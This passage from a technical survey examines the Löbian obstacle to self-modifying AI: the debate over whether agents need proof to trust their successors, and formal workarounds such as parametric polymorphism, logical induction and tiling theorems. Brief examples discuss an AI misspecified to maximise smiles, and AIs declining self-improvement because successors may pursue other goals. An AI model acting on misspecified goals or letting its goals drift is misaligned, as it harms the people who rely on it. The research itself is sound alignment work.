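A designer who tells an agent to wait for proof could also tell it not to, and the agent would then have no need to prove that its rules are sound. So anyone who thinks the Löbian obstacle matters has to explain why an agent should wait. Fallenstein gave the fullest explanation in an interview, MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013). The argument has four steps:

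1. A self-improving AI may rewrite itself billions of times, so it needs extreme confidence that each rewrite preserves its goals.
2. Only mathematical proof gives that much confidence.
3. The AI cannot inspect its later versions in advance, so a proof that they are safe must rely on the general claim that whatever they prove is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, a consistent AI cannot prove this claim about versions that use its own theory.

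If all of this is right, the missing proof does real harm by stopping the AI from improving itself safely. Löb's theorem establishes the last step, but the others are claims about engineering. Fallenstein didn't treat them as certain, and expected any practical AI to reason with probabilities and use proof only for some questions about its own program.

### How reliable each rewrite must be

Suppose an AI makes a billion rewrites. Each has the same independent chance of corrupting its goals, and nobody can undo the damage.

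| Chance of error in each rewrite | Expected number of errors | Chance of no error at all |
|---|---|---|
| one in a billion | 1 | 37% |
| one in 10 billion | 0.1 | 90% |
| one in 100 billion | 0.01 | 99% |

Fallenstein used the last of these figures and said that a risk below one in 100 billion would be enough for a 99% chance of success, though not strictly necessary.

One reason proof isn't necessary is that errors may not be independent. Suppose the AI checks every rewrite by the same method, which has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that will eventually ruin the AI and otherwise never fails. The AI then has a 99% chance of surviving a billion rewrites, or a trillion. Yudkowsky favoured proof in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* because its errors are shared in this way. The AI runs the risk of false axioms once instead of a billion times. Other methods could also have mostly shared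 errors, so this advantage need not be unique to proof.

The risk of each rewrite might also shrink as the AI gets better at checking. A commenter pointed out that if the first rewrite carries a risk of 1 in 100, the next 1 in 1,000, the next 1 in 10,000 and so on, the total risk stays below 2% however many rewrites follow. Another commenter doubted that anything would make the risk fall so quickly.

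Jacob Steinhardt suggested using martingales, which are random processes whose expected future value always equals their current value. Fallenstein illustrated the idea with a civilisation that controls some share of the universe's resources and perishes if its share falls to zero. Suppose it finds a strategy under which its expected share tomorrow is always at least its share today. If it starts with 99%, its expected share at any later date is at least 99%. No share can exceed 100%, so the chance that it still has anything at that date is also at least 99%.

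Applying the idea to an AI would mean replacing the share of resources with some measure of quality that falls to zero in a catastrophe. Nobody in the discussion proposed such a measure, and Fallenstein thought the idea mostly restated the problem. Steinhardt granted that it might be a rephrasing but thought it was useful. It suggests, for instance, letting an AI take a risk only when it expects to learn something that will lower its later risks.

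Martingales allow some rewrites to be riskier than others, but the risks still add up. To have a 99% chance of avoiding any error, an AI can make only about ten rewrites that each carry a risk of one in a thousand. If errors are permanent, nearly all of a billion rewrites must be extraordinarily safe, whatever method the AI uses to check them.

The calculation changes much more if bad rewrites can be repaired. Suppose one rewrite in a million goes wrong, so a billion rewrites include about a thousand bad ones. If a separate check later catches and reverses all but one in a million of these, the chance that any bad rewrite survives is about one in a thousand. This works only if the check is free of the errors it is meant to catch and the rewrites don't alter it.

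In an October 2013 discussion recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky argued that an AI is less likely to repair errors in its goals than errors in its beliefs. If an AI comes to believe that things fall upwards, it will make bad predictions, which its unaffected parts can detect. If a tenth of its goals change, no prediction fails, and the AI has no obvious sign that anything is wrong. Steinhardt asked whether this would still hold for an AI that has to infer its goals from evidence, since a mistake about them would then be like any other false belief. Yudkowsky agreed that someone could build such an AI, but expected about 90% of the work to be in making sure that this arrangement survived self-improvement.

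Yudkowsky's reason seems good for an AI that can rely only on itself. People outside it might notice from its behaviour that its goals have changed, as long as they can still correct it.

The billion rewrites are also an assumption. An AI that made a thousand large rewrites could have an error rate of one in 100,000 per rewrite and still have a 99% chance of success, though a large rewrite may be harder to check. Steinhardt objected that almost any learning is a kind of self-modification, which existing programs do constantly. Yudkowsky answered that the term was meant to cover only deliberate changes to an agent's low-level algorithms. Under that definition, an AI could learn a great deal without changing those algorithms, and might need far fewer than a billion rewrites.

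### Whether only proof is good enough

Tests alone cannot easily establish an error rate of one in 100 billion. To be 95% confident of it, someone would need about 300 billion independent tests without a failure. At one test per second, this would take about 9,500 years.

The tests also have to resemble the situations the AI will later act in. Yudkowsky said in the discussion that Open Philanthropy published that he would happily trust a thousand successful draws from a barrel as evidence about the next draw from the same barrel. But ten thousand trials in simulation followed by one in the real world are not draws from the same barrel. Fallenstein made a similar point about early rewrites. Tests would need to show how the AI will behave after it has become far more intelligent and spread through the solar system, and nobody can simulate that without already having resources on that scale.

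Yudkowsky's example was an AI that makes people happy because this is its only way to make them smile. After thousands of successful tests, it becomes powerful enough to produce smiling faces directly, covers everything with them and no longer makes anyone happy. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, thought the AI was strangely built because it understood in detail what makes people smile, yet had such a crude goal. Yudkowsky replied that the AI had understood the difference between smiles and happiness all along, but that the programmers had not known what its goal was.

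The example is a good objection to relying on tests, but proof would not have helped these programmers either. They could have proved that every later version would keep producing smiles. A proof that a rewrite preserves an AI's goal is valuable only if the goal was right. If there is a 1% chance that the programmers specified the wrong goal, proofs about rewrites cannot raise the chance of a good outcome above 99%.

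Hardware is another limit, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit even in a computer whose program is provably correct. Fallenstein proposed proving theorems about an ideal computer, then using error correction and ordinary probability to show that a real one would almost certainly behave the same way. For parts of the AI where mistakes are recoverable, such as image processing, Fallenstein thought the AI could rely on methods that had worked in practice. It might prove only that these methods work under certain assumptions, which it would have to confirm by observation.

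Steinhardt doubted that an AI would need proof even for changes to its goals or its reasoning. In an online discussion later in 2013, he pointed out that people predict their own behaviour quite well without proof, and said he had yet to see an argument for why AIs should be different. Fallenstein asked him to imagine a computer emulation of his own brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes, while keeping his values. Fallenstein expected that the emulation would either end up broken or with very different values, or realise how much confidence each change required and give up on making a billion of them.

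Human experience is a poor guide here, because people change their minds without changing how their brains are built. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, had gone from fundamentalist Christianity to a scientific worldview, and remarked in the interview that his brain had presumably used the same learning algorithm throughout. Fallenstein added that people may become committed environmentalists or stop being environmentalists, but they do not become "triangularists", who feel morally obliged to make all everyday tools triangular. A new brain design might produce changes that strange.

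Fallenstein eventually suggested that the real disagreement was about whether some form of reasoning closer to human thought than to formal logic could be safe enough for self-modification. Steinhardt agreed that this was essentially right, and said he thought such reasoning likely could be. Neither had any evidence about minds that rewrite themselves a billion times. Fallenstein argued persuasively that ordinary human reasoning has not shown anything like the required reliability. But the interview says only that proof is the one way we know to reach it, which leaves open whether there are others.

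### Successors that are easy to check

Steinhardt's other example was program analysis, in which programs check facts about other programs. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will halt. Analysts work around this limit by letting their tools return "yes", "no" or "unsure". If an AI proposes a rewrite and its tool returns "unsure", the AI can propose a different one.

He sketched how this could work for an AI replacing the part of its program that chooses actions. The AI divides the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups. It then assumes the world can move from one group to another if some state in the first could lead to some state in the second. This allows for more than can really happen, but leaves only finitely many possibilities to check. For example, a program that controls a water tank might divide the possible levels into low, normal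 and overflowing. If no chain of allowed moves leads to "overflowing", the real tank will never overflow.

Another participant, who had written a tool that checks whether programs mix up different types of data, thought the comparison was too generous to AI. The tool worked because its author had already devised the general form of the proof, so the tool only had to fill in the details. An AI that could use only forms of proof supplied by its programmers would have large gaps in its abilities.

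Fallenstein thought Steinhardt had misidentified the problem as the AI rejecting some safe rewrites. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had started by requiring a proof with every rewrite. Steinhardt presumably considered such an AI safe because he believed that a rewrite with a proof of safety really is safe. The problem is that the AI cannot use the same reasoning about its successor.

Fallenstein argued that the AI will need that reasoning because neither the first version nor the people who build it can understand the millionth, which a much more intelligent version will have designed using principles that do not exist yet. They can trust the millionth only because the version before it builds only safe successors, which is true because the version before that one built only safe successors, and so on back to the first.

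This answers the point about undecidability, but Steinhardt's proposal suggests a way to avoid the general claim. Suppose the designers choose a simple test and prove once, in PA, that every program that passes it is safe. The test also requires each program to copy the test unchanged into its successor and to build nothing that fails it. The millionth version is then safe by ordinary induction, because every version before it passed the same test. Nobody needs to understand that version in detail, and no version has to prove that its own theory is sound.

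The drawback is that the test can never change. A version that discovered a better way to recognise safe programs could not use it to choose its successor, and would have to reject any design that was safe for reasons the test could not detect. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to be as free to change itself as possible while remaining sane and stable, and this design gives up part of that freedom. Steinhardt did not expect the loss to be serious, since such techniques already handle fairly complex systems. But those systems were written by people who wanted to understand them, and the techniques may not work as well on programs that nobody can follow.

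Some improvements do not even require a fixed test. One participant imagined a robot arm that bakes cakes in a box that also contains a puppy and a button that kills the puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan that might press the button. The AI proposes to replace a slow method of sorting lists with a faster one. It can prove that both methods put every list in the same order, and therefore that the new program will choose the same actions, only sooner. If the added speed does not affect the puppy's safety, the change is as safe as leaving the program alone. The proof is about lists and does not involve the soundness of the AI's theory.

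So the AI needs the general claim only when its successor will act on proofs that nobody has seen yet and that may use the full strength of the AI's own theory. Nobody has shown how many of the improvements a designer might want involve such proofs.

### A gap in understanding

Paul Christiano agreed with Steinhardt that MIRI had oversold Christiano's result on probability and logic, but thought Steinhardt was missing part of the point. In Christiano's view, nobody had a formal framework for the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". People seem to reason this way successfully, so he concluded that we do not understand something about reasoning. He would accept any justified belief an AI held about its own algorithms, including one it reached by generalising from experience, and did not ask for proof.

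Steinhardt answered that he had not meant to dismiss the problem just because people can solve it. Human reasoning seemed to him so far from hitting the limits described by Gödel's and Löb's theorems that the theorems were an odd place to start. He wanted a concrete example of the obstacle causing trouble. Fallenstein could offer exact models of logical agents that got stuck, but not a realistic AI that did, because nobody could yet write down one of the relevant kind.

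According to Christiano, we lack an explanation of a kind of reasoning, but an AI can reason well without anyone being able to explain why. In a later essay, *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he again accepted that philosophical questions about how to reason under uncertainty about logic remain open. The lack of an explanation could still do harm indirectly. In the discussion of the 2013 paper, a researcher worried that people might build a powerful AI without a good framework for understanding its behaviour. They would then have less idea what to expect from it, even if the AI itself had no difficulty.

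### Soundness as a belief outside the logic

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the agent's problem disappears once we stop treating its reasoning as pure logic. An agent's symbols have to refer to things in its environment, and logic doesn't guarantee that the agent has matched them up correctly. Even without Löb's theorem, we can see that a chess program without a rule for castling can reason perfectly from the rules it has and still be wrong about the game.

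According to the post, any agent that relies on its own conclusions must already believe that its reasoning is sound, and must hold this belief outside the logic to avoid inconsistency. If the agent expects its own proofs to have true conclusions, it should expect the same of other agents' proofs in the same logic, including a successor's.

Demski replied that this does not give the agent trust in itself. An agent that reasons in PA and believes, outside PA, that PA is sound can trust a successor that acts only on proofs in PA. But the agent also acts on its belief that PA is sound, and so would a successor of exactly the same kind. That belief does not cover the actions the successor bases on it.

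The post's author answered that the successor's beliefs don't matter as long as it produces valid proofs in the original logic. This is correct for a successor that only proves theorems, or that acts only on such proofs. It does not help a successor that has to build its own successor. If it may act only on proofs in PA, it gets stuck as the agents in the register task did. If it may also act on the unproved belief, the first agent needs a further belief to cover that one. So the proposal allows one more generation, as replacing PA with PA+1 does, and then the same problem recurs.

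Demski also asked for the design of an agent that would behave differently. The author replied that the agent's reasoning does not change, and that we merely stop requiring it to prove its reasoning sound. Demski objected that an agent with the same reasoning would reach the same conclusions as the one in the 2013 paper, and that our attitude towards an agent does not make it more capable.

Demski seems right about this. If the agent still builds only what it has proved safe, believing in soundness makes no difference, because it may not act on that belief. If it may act on the belief, someone has to specify when, and that would be a new design. The post points towards one by recommending that an agent hold its belief in soundness with less than complete certainty, test it against experience, and revise its logic or its understanding of the symbols when predictions fail. This seems sensible,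 but such an agent no longer waits for proof, and the post does not work out how it would decide whether to build a successor.

### What the 2013 authors claimed

Critics sometimes took *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) to predict that Löb's theorem would prevent people from building self-improving AI. Yudkowsky rejected this reading in the comments on the paper. He expected that the obstacle would not trouble anyone able to build a safe AI, and that they might have resolved it as a side effect of other work. In the paper itself, he and Herreshoff observe that a method that requires the impossible requires too much.

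If a consistent agent cannot prove its own theory sound, the natural conclusion is that this counts more against requiring such a proof than against self-improving AI, and that designers should require something else.

Yudkowsky valued the Löbian obstacle mainly as a precise example of how standard methods fail when an agent reasons about itself. He thought failures of this kind could be disastrous because they might destabilise an agent's goals, but he did not say this of the obstacle in particular. Steinhardt expected researchers to solve most of the problems MIRI was studying while building any advanced AI, but still thought it reasonable for MIRI to pursue them, since it helps when researchers with different intuitions try different things.

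One commenter argued that evolution had produced people who aren't stopped by the obstacle, so ordinary AI development would probably produce AIs that aren't either. Fallenstein replied that evolution had to make people good at planning and at predicting themselves, but never had to make them extremely reliable over a long series of redesigns. This is a fair reply if a safe AI needs that reliability. It also implies that an AI could work about as well as a person even if nobody had solved the problem.

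Demski has continued to work on tiling but has since lost interest in the logical approach. Demski thinks results about agents that reason with probabilities are strong enough, and prefers proving safety properties of a whole system to having an agent prove that each of its actions is safe.

### Results with and without the proof

In the register task, an agent that reasons in PA earns nothing if it has to build another agent that reasons in PA. Nobody can give it the missing proof, but its designer could permit it to build this successor without one. The successor would then write 2 and 6, and the agents would earn 20 dollars. The goal, the task and the rules of inference are the same with or without this permission, so earning nothing is a failure of performance.

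Whether waiting was a bad policy depends on the stakes. With 20 dollars to gain and 1,000 to lose, building the successor pays on average if the chance of a wrong pair is below about 2%. If a wrong pair cost a billion dollars, the chance would have to be below about one in 50 million. An agent that always waits for proof behaves as if no risk were small enough to accept. This may be a reasonable approximation for changes that could permanently corrupt a powerful AI's goals, but it is a poor one for most other decisions.

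A researcher who took part in the discussion of the 2013 paper gave a starker example, in which someone offers an agent 10 dollars to destroy itself. The agent is allowed to refuse only if it can prove that its future decisions will be worth more than 10 dollars. If those decisions will depend on proofs it has not yet found, it may have to take the money. Another agent with the same theory might have earned 20 dollars on each of its last hundred tasks and expect to do about as well on the next. It would refuse, although it cannot prove that its theory is sound either.

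For an agent like this second one, the missing proof is only an unmet demand, because having it would not change the decision. The agent could still go wrong by misjudging its own reliability. If it thought its next hundred tasks would earn only 5 dollars in total, it would accept the offer. That would be a performance failure, but one caused by a bad estimate rather than by the missing proof. According to the researcher, dropping the demand for proof removes the argument that self-trust is impossible, but it doesn't show how an agent can get such estimates right.

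An AI that does not require proof might also hold back from improving itself. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that AIs able to improve themselves will probably avoid doing so, because they will have reason to fear more capable systems, including improved versions of themselves. The paper's arguments are mostly the familiar ones for why people should fear such systems. Salib allows for exceptions, such as an AI that cannot recognise the danger or one that has learned to improve itself safely.

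An AI that refuses an improvement for this reason does worse only if the improved version would have served its goals, and the refusal protects it if that version would have pursued something else. Good evidence that the improvement was safe would change the AI's decision, so a lack of assurance can harm even an AI that does not demand proof. But it needs evidence about the new version's goals, which a proof that the new version's theory of arithmetic is sound would not provide.

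People who want a guarantee before they run an AI are in a similar position. *The Löbian Obstacle and Why You Should Care* discusses AI systems that simulate agents, which may simulate further agents. It says people probably can't formally guarantee the safety of every level without overcoming the obstacle, and suggests looking for a nearly certain informal guarantee or a way to limit the number of levels. People who would accept an informal guarantee lose nothing by lacking a formal one, but those who insist on a formal one won't run the system without it, so they miss its benefits and avoid any harm it would have caused.

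## Trust in a successor on weaker terms than proof

A designer who cannot prove that every successor reasons soundly might settle for a weaker guarantee. The 2013 paper on the Löbian obstacle already contained two designs in which each agent proves enough to build the next, the chain can continue indefinitely, and no agent's theory is weaker than PA. Later proposals changed what an agent has to prove, or replaced proof with probability. Each gives something up, and in some of them the parent gets no new reason to trust its successor.

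### Counting down from a number that does not exist

A chain that starts with PA+1,000,000 ends after a million generations because every theory in it has a definite height. Herreshoff solved this by leaving the height indefinite.

The construction uses a property that every number has, although the agents can confirm this only for one number at a time. One such property is that the number does not encode a proof of "0 = 1" in standard set theory. If set theory is consistent, every number has this property, but neither set theory nor PA can prove that. The agents start with the false axiom that some number lacks the property, and k denotes the smallest such number. Agent 0 has the soundness schema for PA+k, agent 1 for PA+(k−1), agent 2 for PA+(k−2), and so on.

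Agent 0 can prove that agent 1's theory is sound, because everything agent 1 can prove is also provable in PA+k, and agent 0's axioms state that whatever PA+k proves is true. Agent 1 can approve agent 2 in the same way. The countdown never finishes, because there is no k, and agent 1,000 can tell that it has not finished yet by checking that none of the numbers up to 1,000 is k.

Every agent in this chain believes that set theory is inconsistent. If set theory is consistent, this belief is false, though it does not make the agents' own theories inconsistent. But a parent that trusts its child because of a false axiom has no good reason for its trust.

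A variant uses only true axioms, which state that PA+(k−n) is sound if such a number k exists, without asserting that one does. If none exists, set theory is consistent, and so is the child's theory, because its axioms are all theorems of set theory. A consistent theory with enough arithmetic never proves a false claim of the form "every number passes this check", because it could also verify a counterexample, which would contradict the claim. The parent can therefore trust its child about claims of this form, such as that the registers will never hold a wrong pair, but not about claims that something will eventually happen.

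### Safe for κ steps

Fallenstein's design, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent use the same theory. The theory adds to PA a name, κ, for an unspecified number, and a schema that covers every formula φ:

> If κ > 0 and this theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ−1).

An agent may act only after proving that its action is safe for the next κ steps. Suppose a parent wants to build a child that follows the same rule from the next step onwards. The parent knows that if the child acts, the theory proves that the child's action is safe for κ steps. By the schema, the parent can conclude that the action is safe for κ−1 steps. Adding the parent's own step gives κ steps, so the parent may build the child. If κ is 0, the parent has nothing to prove. The child can approve a grandchild in the same way, and so on without limit.

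If κ were 3, for example, the parent would need safety at steps 1 to 3. The child would have to prove safety at steps 2 to 4, but the parent would rely on this only for steps 2 and 3.

We can show from outside the theory that its theorems are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are vacuously true, so the theorems are true. If κ is 1, the new axioms require only that the theorems be true for 0, which we have shown, so the theorems are true for 1 as well. The same argument works for 2, 3 and every later number. The actions are therefore safe for any number of steps.

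The agents cannot use this argument. If their theory proved that κ is greater than 0, it would prove its own soundness schema for sentences that do not mention κ, and by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent. As far as the parent can prove, κ might be 0 and the child's theory might be inconsistent. The parent builds the child anyway because its rule places no requirement on what happens after κ steps. The agents tile because a designer who already accepts that PA is sound wrote a rule that does not require them to prove it.

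### Endless postponement

Fallenstein's design requires a goal that can be split into steps. This requirement seems restrictive, but it is useful because agents that trust their successors completely may leave all the work to them.

In the earlier model where each agent can continue, quit or explode, relying on later agents is the right policy. An agent gets 0 for quitting and −10 for exploding. Agent n gets 1/2ⁿ for continuing, plus whatever the next agent's choice leads to. If they all continue, agent 0's total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2.

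Löb's theorem can help these agents. Suppose PA proves that each agent first checks whether continuing earns at least some amount slightly below its full total. Let φ be the statement that every agent continues. If PA proves φ, it can also prove that continuing earns at least these amounts, so each agent's first search succeeds and each agent continues. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves that if φ is provable, then φ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ, and the agents all continue. The argument fails if any agent might first find a proof in favour of exploding.

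In a variant of the task, the only goal is that some agent eventually presses a button. Each agent waits if it can prove that a later agent will press the button, and otherwise presses it at once. Suppose each agent can also prove that whatever its successor proves is true. Agent 0 reasons that agent 1 will either press the button or prove that a later agent will. Someone will press it in either case, so agent 0 waits. Agent 1 and every agent after it wait for the same reason, so nobody presses the button.

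The agents with Herreshoff's false axiom can make this mistake because they trust their successors about every sentence, including the sentence that someone will press the button. In this case, too much trust causes the performance failure. The variant with true axioms avoids it because its agents do not trust one another about what will eventually happen.

A deadline also solves the problem. If an agent has to press the button by step 100, the agent at step 100 can see that waiting means failure, so earlier agents can rely on it to press. More generally, the problem disappears if every failure to meet the goal would show up after finitely many steps. Many practical goals are like this, since people who want a bridge usually want it by some date.

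### Assertible statements

Weaver tried to give an agent a statement that resembles a claim of its own soundness but does not lead to a contradiction. He adds the word "assertible" to the language of arithmetic. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification of any kind. His theory includes capture, the principle that if A, then A is assertible. It omits the reverse principle, release, that if A is assertible, then A. Weaver regards release as circular because it would guarantee the conclusion of every justification, including those that used release. He also gives up the assumption that every sentence containing the new word is either true or false.

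The sentence "This sentence is not assertible" shows why both omissions are necessary. If the sentence is true, then by capture it is assertible, which it denies, so the theory refutes it. With release, the theory could also prove that the sentence is not assertible, and so contradict itself. If the theory assumed that the sentence is either assertible or not, it could prove that a contradiction is assertible. With neither principle, the argument stops at the refutation.

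Weaver adds an axiom that the theory's other axioms are assertible. The theory then proves, as a single sentence, that all of its theorems are assertible. To let an agent use this result, Weaver allows it to take any action on the basis of "A is assertible" that it could take on the basis of A. An agent that learns that an assistant has proved A may then act without fetching the proof. If an agent can prove that, for every n, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence starting at n reaches 0, it may act on Goodstein's theorem.

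If the original arithmetic is sound, no false sentence of arithmetic is provably assertible. Consistency is not enough to guarantee this. Weaver's example is the consistent theory formed by adding to PA the axiom that PA is inconsistent. When extended with his principles, this theory proves that "0 = 1" is assertible. It then proves that every sentence is assertible, so under Weaver's rule an agent with this theory may do anything. The rule is therefore safe only if the designer was right to trust the agent's arithmetic. The agent's theorem about assertibility does not help justify that trust, since the unsound theory proves the same theorem about itself.

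To let a successor act by itself, Weaver also introduces an infinite sequence of constants, κ₁, κ₂, and so on, each 1 less than the one before. The first agent may act if it is assertible that it is assertible that … its action meets the goal, with "assertible" repeated κ₁ times. Its successor uses κ₂ repetitions, where κ₂ = κ₁ − 1. Accepting the successor's judgement adds one layer of assertibility, which brings the total back to κ₁, so the first agent may activate the successor.

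No list of ordinary whole numbers can decrease forever, but any finite part of such a list can exist. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so the constants do not produce a contradiction. Weaver concedes that the device is non-standard and suspects that the problem as posed has no standard solution. His derivation also works for any goal and counts activating the next agent as an action. If the goal is that someone eventually presses a button, the agents may keep activating successors forever without any of them pressing it.

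### Giving up a principle about belief

Löb's proof needs a theory to prove that whatever is provable is provably provable. The corresponding principle for belief is that anyone who believes something also believes that they believe it. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, proposes giving up this principle. The standard logics of knowledge and belief include or imply it, so they become inconsistent when we add sentences that refer to themselves. In the most popular logic of knowledge, for instance, an agent would know every sentence.

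Ahrenbach's replacement requires only that when an agent believes something, it does not rule out knowing it. The agent still knows only truths, and its beliefs are consistent. This is an attractive description of a modest person, and Löb's proof no longer works.

A simpler argument still does, however. Consider the sentence "I do not know this sentence."

1. Whatever the agent knows is true, so if it knew the sentence, it would not know it. It therefore does not know it.
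2. That is what the sentence states, so the logic has proved the sentence.
3. In Ahrenbach's logic, the agent knows whatever the logic proves, so it knows the sentence.

The first and third lines of the argument contradict each other, and the argument never uses the principle that Ahrenbach removed. Ahrenbach insists that a logic for human-like agents must allow sentences about themselves, so the proposed logic of knowledge fails by its own standard.

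The argument assumes that whatever is known is true, so it does not apply to a logic of belief alone. An agent might consistently believe that its beliefs don't contradict one another, as long as it sometimes believes something without believing that it believes it. That limitation is realistic for people but strange for a program that can read its own memory. A proof-based agent that uses PA cannot have it, because PA proves that whenever a statement is provable in PA, its provability is also provable in PA.

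### Almost exact knowledge of one's own probabilities

The result that Christiano's workshop reached in November 2012, which he, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász described in a 2013 draft paper, concerns an agent that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those probabilities. Their reflection principle applies to every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

> If the agent's probability for φ lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it does.

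The agent therefore knows its own probabilities to any degree of accuracy, but may not know them exactly. The difference matters for sentences such as this one:

> If my probability for this sentence is 1, the moon is cheese.

Suppose the agent knew its probabilities exactly. If its probability for the sentence were below 1, it would be certain that the "if" part was false. A conditional with a false "if" part is true, so its probability would be 1 after all. The probability must therefore be 1. The agent would know this, so it would be certain of the "if" part and hence that the moon is cheese. The same argument would make it certain of anything, just as a theory that proves its own soundness proves everything.

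Under the reflection principle, the probability is still 1. The agent is certain that the probability is above every fraction below 1, but the principle does not make it certain that the probability is exactly 1. The agent can be certain that the probability falls short of 1 by less than any positive fraction. It is then certain that the "if" part is false, which makes the sentence true whether or not its claim about the moon is true.

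Some assignment of probabilities provably satisfies the principle for all sentences at once. The drawback looks small, since the agent is wrong about itself by less than any measurable amount. Demski and colleagues mention a more practical difficulty, which is that no feasible computation produces such probabilities. The principle also gives the agent no reason to rely on its probabilities, since it covers only what they are, not whether they are any good.

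Jessica Taylor, Christiano and Fallenstein later found another way for probabilistic agents to represent themselves and similar agents. As *Seeking collaborators* explains, the method assumes that a computation can look ahead to the result of any computation, including itself. This makes trust easy, because a parent can foresee everything its child will do. Real agents can't do this, and a parent that could wouldn't need to trust its child's judgement.

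### Trusting tomorrow's beliefs

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a computable alternative, logical induction, in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and keeps revising them as it calculates. Its probabilities behave like prices in a market where a share in a sentence pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true. The inductor must set these prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

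A common argument for the laws of probability is that someone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. The argument is fair only if the bookmaker knows no more than the bettor. Demski and colleagues point out that this condition becomes unclear when both have the same facts but one has done more calculation. Garrabrant avoids the difficulty by requiring only that the inductor not be easy to exploit.

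The inductor's self-trust follows from this requirement. Suppose it assigns a probability of 10% today to the trillionth digit of π being 7. Conditional on its probability rising above 99% after more calculation, its probability today is already about 99% or more. If an inductor kept giving its later opinions less weight than this, a trader could profit from the difference. The property holds approximately and in the long run, and the threshold has to be slightly blurred. Otherwise a sentence stating that its own later probability will be below the threshold would be a counterexample.

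The AI that had to choose between deducing and guessing could not prove that tomorrow's deductions would be right. An inductor in its place can expect tomorrow's opinion about the boxes to be better than today's, without a general premise that its rules are sound. This expectation is much closer to what a parent needs than knowledge of its present probabilities. We can prove that the inductor will come to expect this, but the inductor does not have to prove it itself.

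To choose a box, an agent needs more than an opinion about a digit. It has to estimate what would happen if it opened each box, including the one it will leave closed. If a bet about the closed box is cancelled when nobody opens it, a trader cannot profit from correcting a bad estimate, so the agent might avoid box B forever because of a mistake it never tests. Even if the present agent trusts the later agent's beliefs, the later agent might not act on them as the present agent wants.

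Demski and colleagues also note that the inductor's first probabilities can be almost anything, which is bad for an agent that relies on them to decide what it should have committed itself to. They add that it is unclear what counts as an observation when beliefs change through calculation alone. The paper sketches, as conjectures, extra conditions that might fill these gaps. *Seeking collaborators* reports that a limited tiling result already exists for agents that decide by logical induction.

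### Leaving later choices alone

Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. This definition does not mention proof. The two may be the same agent at different times, and an agent that does not trust its later self wants to change its own later choices.

Ordinary ways of making decisions can fail this test. In one of the paper's examples, someone who can predict you perfectly flips a fair coin. On heads, they ask you for 10 dollars, and on tails, they give you 100 dollars if you would have paid on heads. Before the flip, being someone who pays is worth 45 dollars on average. Once the coin has landed on heads, you gain nothing by paying. An agent that always acts on its latest information would refuse to pay, so before the flip it would want to reprogram itself to pay.

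Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, tells an agent to do whatever it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In the later of Dai's two versions, the agent chooses a complete plan for every situation at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if how well it does depends only on its resulting behaviour, because it could plan the same behaviour without the modification. They find this unsatisfying because an agent that has planned everything does not have to trust any later choice.

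Dai's original version chooses each action separately, while uncertain about the others, and this can leave the agent with a worse outcome than it could have reached. Suppose it has to choose twice between a red and a green button. It knows which choice it is making, but at the second it doesn't remember the first. It gets 10 dollars for green both times, 5 dollars for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, pressing red is worth 4 dollars and pressing green is worth 2. It therefore presses red, although it would earn more if it could commit to pressing green both times. A tiling theorem for this version has to assume that such problems do not arise.

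The main theorem has five assumptions. One is that a modification can force only a single choice at some other time, and that this choice isn't itself a modification. The table shows how the other four work for an agent that will decide in the evening whether to sell a painting. In the morning, it can rewire itself so that it is certain to sell. It estimates the value of selling at 10 and of keeping the painting at 6, and nothing else it does in the morning matters.

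| What the agent considers in the morning | Estimated value | Assumption used |
|---|---|---|
| Rewire itself to sell | 10 | |
| Leave its program alone and happen to sell | 10 | Rewiring has no cost or benefit except through the choice it forces |
| Leave its program alone and take whichever evening action belongs to the best overall combination | at least 10 | "Faith in Joint Argmax" |
| Leave its program alone and take whichever evening action looks best by itself | the same | The separate choices do not get in each other's way |
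| Leave its program alone | the same | The agent knows that it chooses in this way |

The agent therefore has no reason to modify itself. It does not have to know in the morning which action it will choose in the evening, so the theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle that an agent should not have to predict its successor's actions.

The trust comes from the assumption in the third row, Faith in Joint Argmax. Only this assumption implies that leaving the choice to the later agent is worth as much as forcing the best action now. The other assumptions describe how the evening choice is made and what a modification does to it. They can still hold if the agent is unsure how well it will work out which action is best, and estimates the value of "whichever is best" at only 8. In that case the agent prefers to rewire itself, because forcing a sale is worth 10.

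An agent that could do every calculation instantly would easily meet this condition, since it would know that selling is best. The condition is demanding for any other agent. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. They had criticised their own previous theorem for assuming without justification that the agent believes its decisions are good. The new assumption is narrower but serves much the same purpose.

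The condition also permits overconfidence. An agent that values its evening choice at 50 satisfies "at least 10", even if it will keep the painting and get 6. The theorem shows that this agent will leave its program alone, but not that it should. That is enough if the aim is to keep an agent's design stable, but a person deciding whether to trust an AI mainly needs to know how accurate the estimate is.

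### Learning how far to trust

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to replace this faith with experience. It shows that if an agent undervalues its later choice by some amount, it expects to gain at most that amount from modifying itself. In the painting example, an agent that values the evening choice at 8 undervalues it by 2, and expects to gain 2 from rewiring itself. The paper then argues that, under further conditions, the average error shrinks towards zero as an agent faces the same decisions repeatedly and learns from the results.

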